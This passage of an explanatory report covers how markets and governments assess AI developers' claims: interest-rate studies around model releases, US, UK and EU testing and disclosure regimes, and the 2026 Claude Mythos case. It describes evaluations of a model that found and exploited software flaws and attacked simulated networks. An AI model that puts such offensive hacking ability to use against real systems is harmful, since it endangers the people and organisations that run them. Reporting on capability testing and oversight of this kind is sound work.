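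Both companies' shares had more than recovered their losses from February and March and were up roughly 60% for the year. In early June the companies forecast faster growth, but their shares fell after they reported earnings. Joseph Gallo, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said investors had "probably got a little over their skis" because many of the benefits of AI would take years to arrive. Testing Mythos could show how well it finds software flaws, but not whether frightened customers would spend more with CrowdStrike or ask an AI developer to do the work instead.

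### What interest rates should do if investors expect transformative AI

A transformative-capability claim should affect more than a few companies' shares. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should raise long-term real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, so borrowers must offer them more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save either. A simple version of the theory is:

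real interest rate ≈ impatience + (s × expected growth) + annual chance of extinction

Here s measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Suppose impatience is 1% and s is 1. With expected growth of 2% a year and no risk of extinction, the real rate is 3%. If investors come to expect growth of 10%, the rate is 11%. If they expect growth to stay at 2% but see a 5% chance of extinction each year, the rate is 8%. The formula omits uncertainty about future income, which makes people save more and so lowers the rate.

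In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it. By this reasoning, an investor can't consistently trust both market prices and developers' boldest forecasts.

The link between growth and interest rates is too weak to support this argument. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing." If AI's main benefit is new goods that nobody can buy yet, such as a cure for ageing, people might save more now to afford them later.

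In the main scenario of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if AI's profits go to people who own risky assets while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. Low rates would then be compatible with a widespread belief in transformative AI.

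High rates are just as hard to interpret. In May 2026 the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached its highest since 2007. Analysts quoted in Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) blamed inflation, expectations about the Federal Reserve, and heavy borrowing by technology companies to build data centres. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argued that the borrowing mattered less as these companies' bonds became less similar to government debt. None of these explanations requires investors to expect explosive growth or extinction.

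### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in bond yields around specific dates are easier to connect to AI than the general level of yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around major releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks. For some bonds, the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved similarly. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that yields would have risen if the releases had made investors expect faster growth or greater danger.

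Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. For 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release date, and for 13 it moved later. They used two tests of whether chance could explain the falls in yields. The first compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. The second kept the pattern of release dates but moved the bond data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. The table gives the p-values from these tests, adjusted for the number of different bonds tested. Each is the probability of a movement at least as large as the one observed if releases had no effect.

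| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted data, 15 days either side | Shifted data, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier (17) | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later (13) | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The 17 releases that seemed to be good news about AI progress meet that standard in three of the four tests, while the other 13 are far from meeting it in any of them. The shifted-data test is less likely to detect a real effect, partly because releases after early July 2025 had to be left out.

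The longer windows around the 30 releases overlap, so the sample is effectively smaller than it looks. Each window covers 61 trading days, for a total of 1,830 days in a period that contained only about 800. Andrews and Farboodi separate the overlapping effects by assuming that every release has the same effect and that these effects are additive, which they acknowledge is imperfect. Other news could also have affected prices. Two of the models came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The results remain statistically significant when any single date is removed, but not when certain sets of two or three are.

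The results depend even more on which models are included. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) examined 47 models, 23 of them with open weights. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release and rose by about the same amount around the typical open one, so the overall effect was roughly zero. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's most striking result. Investors may expect open and closed models to benefit different people, but the technology is similar enough that something other than AI could also have caused the opposite movements.

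Even if the releases lowered yields, economists disagree about what investors had learned. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release either reduced expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or reduced the annual probability of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the reductions total about 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and consider the model's assumptions implausible. They also discuss the possibility that AI enriches wealthy people who save much of their income, which would increase demand for safe bonds.

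Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, interpret the same falls in yields as good news. When the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax while its spending rises only slightly, so its debt becomes safer. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower yields by about 0.7 points. Across the 17 releases they discuss, the ten-year yield fell by an average of 0.09 points over fifteen days. By their calculation, the average release would have raised expected growth by only about 0.013 points.

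The evidence that releases made US debt safer is mixed. If they had, the price of insurance against a government default should have fallen, but Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that it did. Kung and colleagues also acknowledge that Congress might spend the extra revenue on tax cuts. Similar movements in yields are consistent with investors expecting either slower or faster growth, so they are a poor basis for judging whether a developer's forecast is credible.

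For shares, by contrast, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear effect of releases on the S&P 500 or Nvidia. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compared companies by how sensitive their shares were to AI and found that the more sensitive shares did better in short windows around 29 releases by leading developers. The gap was smaller around 36 releases by other developers. The findings are compatible because a release can favour some companies over others without moving the whole market.

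A high price for AI shares may reflect fear rather than optimism. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes a model in which investors buy these shares as insurance against losing their income to AI. AI agents wrote the paper, apart from a preface by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board. If the paper's explanation is right, a developer could raise its own share price by making people fear for their jobs.

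### How a false claim does harm through prices

A false claim can misdirect capital by making a developer look more valuable and its competitors less so. Suppose a sound software company worth $1 billion wants to raise $100 million to fund an investment by selling new shares. Its existing owners would give up about 9% of the company. If a false claim about a rival AI product cuts the software company's value to $800 million, they would have to give up about 11% or cancel the investment. The AI product's developer could raise money on better terms and spend it on data centres for a product that doesn't work.

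Shareholders in the supposedly displaced company lose most if they sell before the truth comes out. CrowdStrike's shares rose more than 70% in the two months after the end of March 2026, recovering everything they had lost since February, and anyone who sold at the end of March missed that gain. When prices recover, headlines about the billions "wiped out" in a day overstate the lasting harm, because much of what the sellers lose goes to the people who bought from them. But the sellers may have no remedy, because the 2022 appeals court ruling on Rule 10b-5 stops them from suing the AI company.

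People who know about an announcement in advance can profit whether or not the claim is true. An employee of an AI developer could borrow $1 million of a legal publisher's shares and sell them the day before her company announces a legal product. If the shares fall 10%, she can buy them back for $900,000, return them and keep $100,000, less her costs. Even if the product never works, she can profit as long as other investors believe in it for a few hours. Investigators may also be slower to notice these trades than trades in her employer's shares.

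In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a typical model release. They note that outside experts had early access to some of the models, though this doesn't show that anyone traded on that access. As more companies test models before release, more people will be able to trade on early knowledge of them.

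## How governments test claims and compel disclosure

A government that doubts a developer's claims can test the model itself or punish the developer for lying, whereas an investor can only ask for better evidence. In the US, federal agencies test models with developers' consent, while California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure. The European Union has both powers, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that refuse to cooperate.

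### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The Trump administration later renamed it CAISI. Axios noted that CAISI had continued to test models, although it was widely expected to shift from safety to helping the industry move faster. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities.

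By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. The agreements let experts from other agencies take part and allow some of the work to be done in classified facilities.

Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI needs this version to find out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, because criminals may steal the model or get around its filters. Investors, however, need to know how well the product works for paying customers, which tests of this version don't measure. For example, CAISI could have confirmed that Claude Fable 5 was excellent at biology while biologists who paid for it were getting refusals.

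NIST's announcement didn't list the models or give any results, so an investor could learn from it that testing had taken place but not whether any model had done badly. CAISI does publish some evaluations, including one of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In July 2026 NIST also launched a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). If developers can't train on that data, the platform could check ordinary performance claims without the contamination that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable.

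### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, after officials became alarmed by the models' growing ability to find software flaws. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), he had pulled an earlier version on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would hold American companies back in their competition with China. Under that version, the government would have asked developers for up to 90 days of access to a model before its release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed order allows up to 30.

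The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up the process, which meant building a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations and choosing a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, consults other officials and then decides which models are above the threshold. The order calls these models "covered frontier models".

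A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as covered. If it will, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

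Government access is subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court against the government, so an investor or competitor can't use it to demand the results.

The 90-day window is about twice as long as the training delay that Amodei considered very substantial. A developer can avoid any delay by sharing the model while it finishes its own tests, but the government may then examine a different version from the one customers get.

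The designation depends only on cyber capability. CAISI can test for other dangers under its own agreements, but a developer's claim that AI has doubled the speed of its research doesn't affect whether its model is covered. The order may help check public claims about software vulnerabilities, though, because it created a Treasury-led clearinghouse that finds and validates them. If a developer announced that its model had found 5,000 serious flaws, the clearinghouse could count how many were real, provided the developer submitted them.

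### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). Officials went through the final version with invited companies on 4 August. They did not intend to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

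People briefed on the meetings described some of the framework's contents for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release. That should make the results more relevant to the released product, although a developer can still change a model in the 30 days before release.

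The framework leaves out open-weight models, though Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering whether to include them. A government can order a company to switch off a closed model, but it can't recall an open model's weights once they have been downloaded to thousands of computers. This makes testing before release more valuable for open models than for closed ones, so the exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because the review could put American open models at a disadvantage against Chinese ones.

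Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued to enforce its request (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October it withheld another 30 records in full, including a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026).

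The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other statutes protect, and privileged internal documents. Constantin had reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Perhaps only some passages of the framework are classified, or officials classified it later.

The government has good reasons to keep its test questions and thresholds secret. Developers could train on published questions, and published thresholds could show foreign governments what worries the NSA. These reasons don't apply to basic facts such as which companies can take part or how the government chooses trusted partners. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that officials mostly left open-source developers out of the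 preview. *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that, according to some in the industry, companies that have never read the rules may decide not to volunteer.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the benchmark. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, and the window is only 30 days, but it could check the benchmark before any model arrived.

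Secrecy also weakens the pressure on developers to disclose their results, for the reason Dye gave. A developer that says nothing about a government test may have done badly, done well, or never taken one. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

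Some critics doubt that the system is really voluntary. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that it is a "de facto licensing regime." That goes further than the order's text, which rules out mandatory licensing. But Arnold & Porter point out that the order doesn't say what happens to a developer that declines, which leaves agencies free to create incentives. Developers may also doubt that they can safely refuse because the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 less than two weeks after Trump signed the order.

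### British and European testers

UK AISI also needs developers' consent to access unreleased models. If a developer refuses, UK AISI can do little except wait for the release. It chooses its own tests and publishes more about them than the US government does, including its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2. It has also released Inspect, its testing software, so outsiders can run similar tests on models they have access to.

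The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the legal power to check whether developers have complied with it. The Commission will normally start by asking the developer for documents. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate what the law calls systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. The developer must provide access, which can extend to source code.

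A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would have annual revenue of about $67 billion, 3% of which is about $2 billion. The actual limit would probably be lower, because the law uses the previous financial year's turnover and Anthropic has been growing fast.

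However, the Act largely excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission can therefore test a released model more easily than an unreleased one, even though outsiders know least about unreleased models.

| Tester | Who chooses the tests | Version tested | What becomes public | If the developer declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | CAISI, with help from other agencies | Released and unreleased, often with fewer safeguards | Selected evaluations | No stated penalty |
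| Agencies under the June order | The NSA and other agencies | Unreleased, preferably near-final | No results so far | No stated penalty |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | Released, and unreleased by agreement | Selected reports and some software | No penalty |
| European Commission | The Commission or its appointed experts | Mainly models on the EU market | No general duty to publish results | A fine or restrictions on the model |

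### What developers must publish and report

Disclosure laws put the burden on the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*). The EU's strictest duties apply to models that pose systemic risks, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does.

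| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Summary of training data |
| Reports to regulators | Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months | Technical documents on request |
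| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| False statements banned | About catastrophic risk or compliance with the developer's own framework | In required reports to the state | In answers to the Commission's requests |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

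SB 53's transparency reports matter most to outsiders. In them, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. It therefore has to disclose a lack of independent testing, which it could leave out of a launch announcement. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

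SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its ban on false statements about such risks covers exaggerations as well as reassurances, so a developer that invented a danger to impress investors could break the law. A sincere warning that turned out to be wrong would be lawful if it was reasonable at the time.

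Neither state law bans lies about ordinary performance, such as a false claim that a model is the best at programming. The penalties are also tiny for the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The laws are more likely to influence developers by creating records that others can use against them.

Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while xAI challenged it, reasoning that consumers could use the information to judge a model's quality. xAI is appealing. Outsiders could also use the information to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, but only if the developer describes its sources in enough detail.

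### When regulators and investors hear different things

A developer that gives regulators one account of a model and investors another may face two cases over the same facts, which Pao and colleagues call "dual misrepresentation risk". The investors' suit against General Motors and Cruise shows how this can arise. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, and people learned about the dragging only after California suspended the company's permit.

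The court compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences sufficient for investors to allege that the statements were false and that the company had the required state of mind. In 2024, Cruise also admitted giving federal safety officials a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

An AI developer could make the same mistake more subtly. Pao and colleagues imagine a company whose transparency report describes an incident-reporting system for one family of models. Its chief executive then tells investors that the company has such a system for everything its customers build. Both statements might come from honest people who never checked them against each other. Pao and colleagues advise companies to check words such as "all" and "fully", and to write down the factual basis for each claim about AI before making it. That record would also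 be useful to outsiders if they could see it.

Connecticut's S.B. 5 could help investors prove what executives knew. It requires large frontier developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of employees' anonymised reports of catastrophic risk. If a summary contradicted the company's annual report, executives would struggle to claim that nobody had told them.

A developer may want investors to think that its models run its research almost on their own, and regulators to think that people are firmly in charge. The mutual discipline that Farrell and Gibbons describe would restrain the developer only if both audiences heard the same statement, but much of what these laws require is confidential. California, for example, exempts the incident reports and risk summaries from its public records law. Investors would normally see them only during a lawsuit, after losing their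 money.

### Lying to the US government

Developers can refuse to take part in CAISI's tests, but those that take part can't lawfully lie. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction. The law applies even if the speaker isn't under oath and has no duty to answer, so an executive who gave CAISI invented test logs could be prosecuted. The maximum sentence for most such offences is five years in prison.

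Companies that sell to the government also face the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't need to prove an intent to defraud. A company found liable has to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.

Suppose an agency pays $40 million for an AI system to process benefit applications because the developer said it made errors in 1% of cases. The true rate is 20%, and the system is worth only $15 million. The developer owes three times the $25 million loss, or $75 million, plus penalties. An employee who sues on the government's behalf normally receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government joins the case, or roughly $11 million to $19 million here. That is far more than the average SEC award of $2.4 million.

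The falsehood also has to be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that paying a claim in full despite knowing that the company broke a requirement is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that keeps paying after it discovers the 20% error rate could therefore undermine its own case.

Employees with safety concerns have other ways to report them. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't protect a salesperson who notices that a benchmark score is fake, although the SEC's whistleblower programme might. In Europe, the Commission's AI Office accepts anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act. Classified testing makes reporting harder, because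 an employee who learns a classified result can report it only to an authorised official, and giving it to a journalist can be a crime.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Governments also learn about models by using them. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the armed forces carry out. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

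The dispute was over the terms of use, not Claude's capabilities. The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for directing private industry, to get the model on its own terms, which suggests it thought the model was useful. If anything, the developer made the more modest claim, because Amodei argued that current AI wasn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

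Investors shouldn't treat a government's decision to buy or ban a product as a test result, since it may have little to do with how well the product works. Someone who saw only the words "supply-chain risk" could easily have concluded that government testers had found a fault in Claude. Meanwhile CAISI, another part of the government, went on testing it, and in May a spokesperson told Axios that CAISI's partnership with Anthropic was "ongoing".

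### Too few testers, too close to the industry

CAISI completed a little over 40 evaluations in the 21 months to May 2026, or about two a month. Anthropic alone released three versions of Fable in five months. If all five of CAISI's partners worked at that pace, they would produce three new versions a month, not counting Chinese models or retests of old ones. CAISI would have to skip some or test them less thoroughly. Experienced staff are also hard to recruit when developers want the same people. In 2026, CAISI reportedly pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.

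CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and it serves as the industry's main point of contact in the government. This could affect which results it publishes, even if it carries out every test honestly. In 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Outsiders can check much of that because DeepSeek publishes its weights, but they can't check CAISI's unpublished tests of American models. A reader who relied on the published evaluations could therefore get too favourable an impression of American models.

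The NSA has less reason to promote the industry, but it is even more secretive and may want to use the models it tests. Moving all testing to a new agency with no ties to developers would reduce the conflict of interest, but the agency would still need developers' cooperation and engineers who understand frontier models, many of whom have worked for them. For now, outsiders should give more weight to a US agency's criticism of an American model than to its praise, because the agency has more reason to reassure the public than to alarm it.

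## How one announcement moved governments: Claude Mythos in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and US officials warned the heads of the largest banks about it the same day. British financial regulators were in urgent talks by the end of that week. Almost everything the public knew about the model at that point came from Anthropic.

### What Anthropic published and what it withheld

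Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said it had no plans to release the model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

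According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict access.

Anthropic described flaws that developers had already fixed, so outsiders could check them by reading the fixes. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, and the rest were in the core of Linux. Previously unknown flaws are also a good test of a model because it can't have memorised them during training.

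The company withheld nearly everything else. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported that over 99% of the flaws remained unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers. For some of these flaws, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Practically no one could write a different document that produces the same string. Until Anthropic publishes the document, outsiders can't check its contents, and the researchers admitted that it could be empty. Once it is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the document in April.

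The figure of "thousands" was partly an extrapolation. Security contractors hired by Anthropic had checked 198 of the model's reports and given the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues expected more than a thousand further critical flaws, and thousands of slightly less serious ones, if that rate held for the remaining reports.

### The bank chiefs' meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the bank chiefs on Tuesday 7 April, although some accounts give a later date. Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026) and Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reported that the meeting took place at the Treasury on the Tuesday of that week. A memo from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair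 Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), gave the full date. The news aggregator SentiSense's *UK Regulators Rush to Assess Risks of Anthropic's AI Model* dated the meeting to 10 April, perhaps because a White House adviser confirmed it on television that day. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reprinted the Reuters story on 13 April with the words "this week" unchanged, which makes the meeting appear to have been a week later.

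The earlier date means officials were probably not reacting to the public announcement. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the US government, and the press had reported on the company's leaked drafts in March.

The heads of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo attended. They were in Washington anyway for an industry group meeting, according to OODA Loop. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, but his bank was already a launch partner. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that officials feared for the whole financial system and were not simply continuing the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

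Kevin Hassett, the White House adviser who confirmed the meeting, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the restriction as its own decision. A restriction made at the government's request is weaker as a costly signal because it reveals less about the company's own beliefs.

Other countries followed within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's main banks on 10 April. Two days later Reuters (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported urgent talks among the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The Bank of England also put Mythos on the agenda of a group that helps financial firms prepare for disruption, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026). By then some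 Wall Street banks were testing the model.

British officials may have known more than the public. UK AISI later described its first tests of Mythos as "pre-deployment", so it could have briefed regulators before publishing anything.

### What UK AISI tested

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos succeeded on 73% of attempts at the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

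The second kind was a simulated attack on a company's network. It had 32 steps, and UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Mythos succeeded in three of only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. If the two models were equally good, all three successes would still come from Mythos about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is better evidence of progress because it uses all 20 attempts.

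The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI had also given Mythos initial access to the network. UK AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems, but it could not say for sure whether well-defended ones were at risk. Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, although it got stuck in the office computers before reaching the industrial part.

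These results supported Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. They did not show whether the model had found thousands of flaws in widely used software, because UK AISI built the targets itself.

### The open letter of 15 April

Eight days after the announcement, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to British business leaders. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that UK AISI had found Mythos substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. This was accurate, but the letter left out the evaluation's lack of defenders and the caveat about well-defended systems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, did report these significant limits.

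The ministers also wrote that "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. UK AISI's figures, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, covered only cyber tasks. They tracked the length of tasks that models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos then beat both trends, so the ministers may have had a newer estimate.

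A doubling time of 4.7 months means roughly a sixfold increase in a year, while four months means eightfold. That difference is less serious than the shift from the length of certain cyber tasks to the capabilities of frontier models in general.

The exaggeration probably did little harm, because the ministers only asked boards to discuss cyber risk, get a basic government-backed security certificate and sign up for free warnings about attacks. They acknowledged that companies should take the same steps against ordinary hackers.

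Other regulators built on the letter. Natalie Black of Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services with links to both the letter and the evaluation. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury warned on 15 May that frontier models already surpassed a skilled human practitioner in cyber skills, and worked faster and at lower cost. UK AISI was more cautious because it still had no results against defended networks.

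### Was Mythos much better than earlier models?

Some critics thought that officials and journalists had mistaken ordinary progress for a breakthrough. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport pointed out that researchers had worried about AI hacking since at least 2024, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. On CyberGym, a benchmark that asks models to reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Newport called this solid incremental progress, but it also nearly halved the failure rate, from 33.4% to 16.9%.

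Newport also cited an experiment by AISLE, a security company, in which eight cheap open models all recognised a flaw Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had shown them the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint. A reader commenting on Newport's essay quoted AISLE's warning that the results were an upper limit on what these models could do by themselves. Anthropic had also narrowed the search by pointing each copy of Mythos at a particular file, but it hadn't told the model where in the file to look or whether the file contained a flaw.

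The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. UK AISI's later tests partly support him. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos. A newer version of Mythos finished it in six of ten and also completed the industrial simulation, which no other model had done. These tests measured attacks on networks rather than the search for unknown flaws, so they don't show whether Schneier is right.

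GPT-5.5's result weakens the idea that Anthropic's model was unique, but it supports the company's April warning that other developers would soon have similar models. UK AISI had evidence of one within about six weeks.

### The browser test

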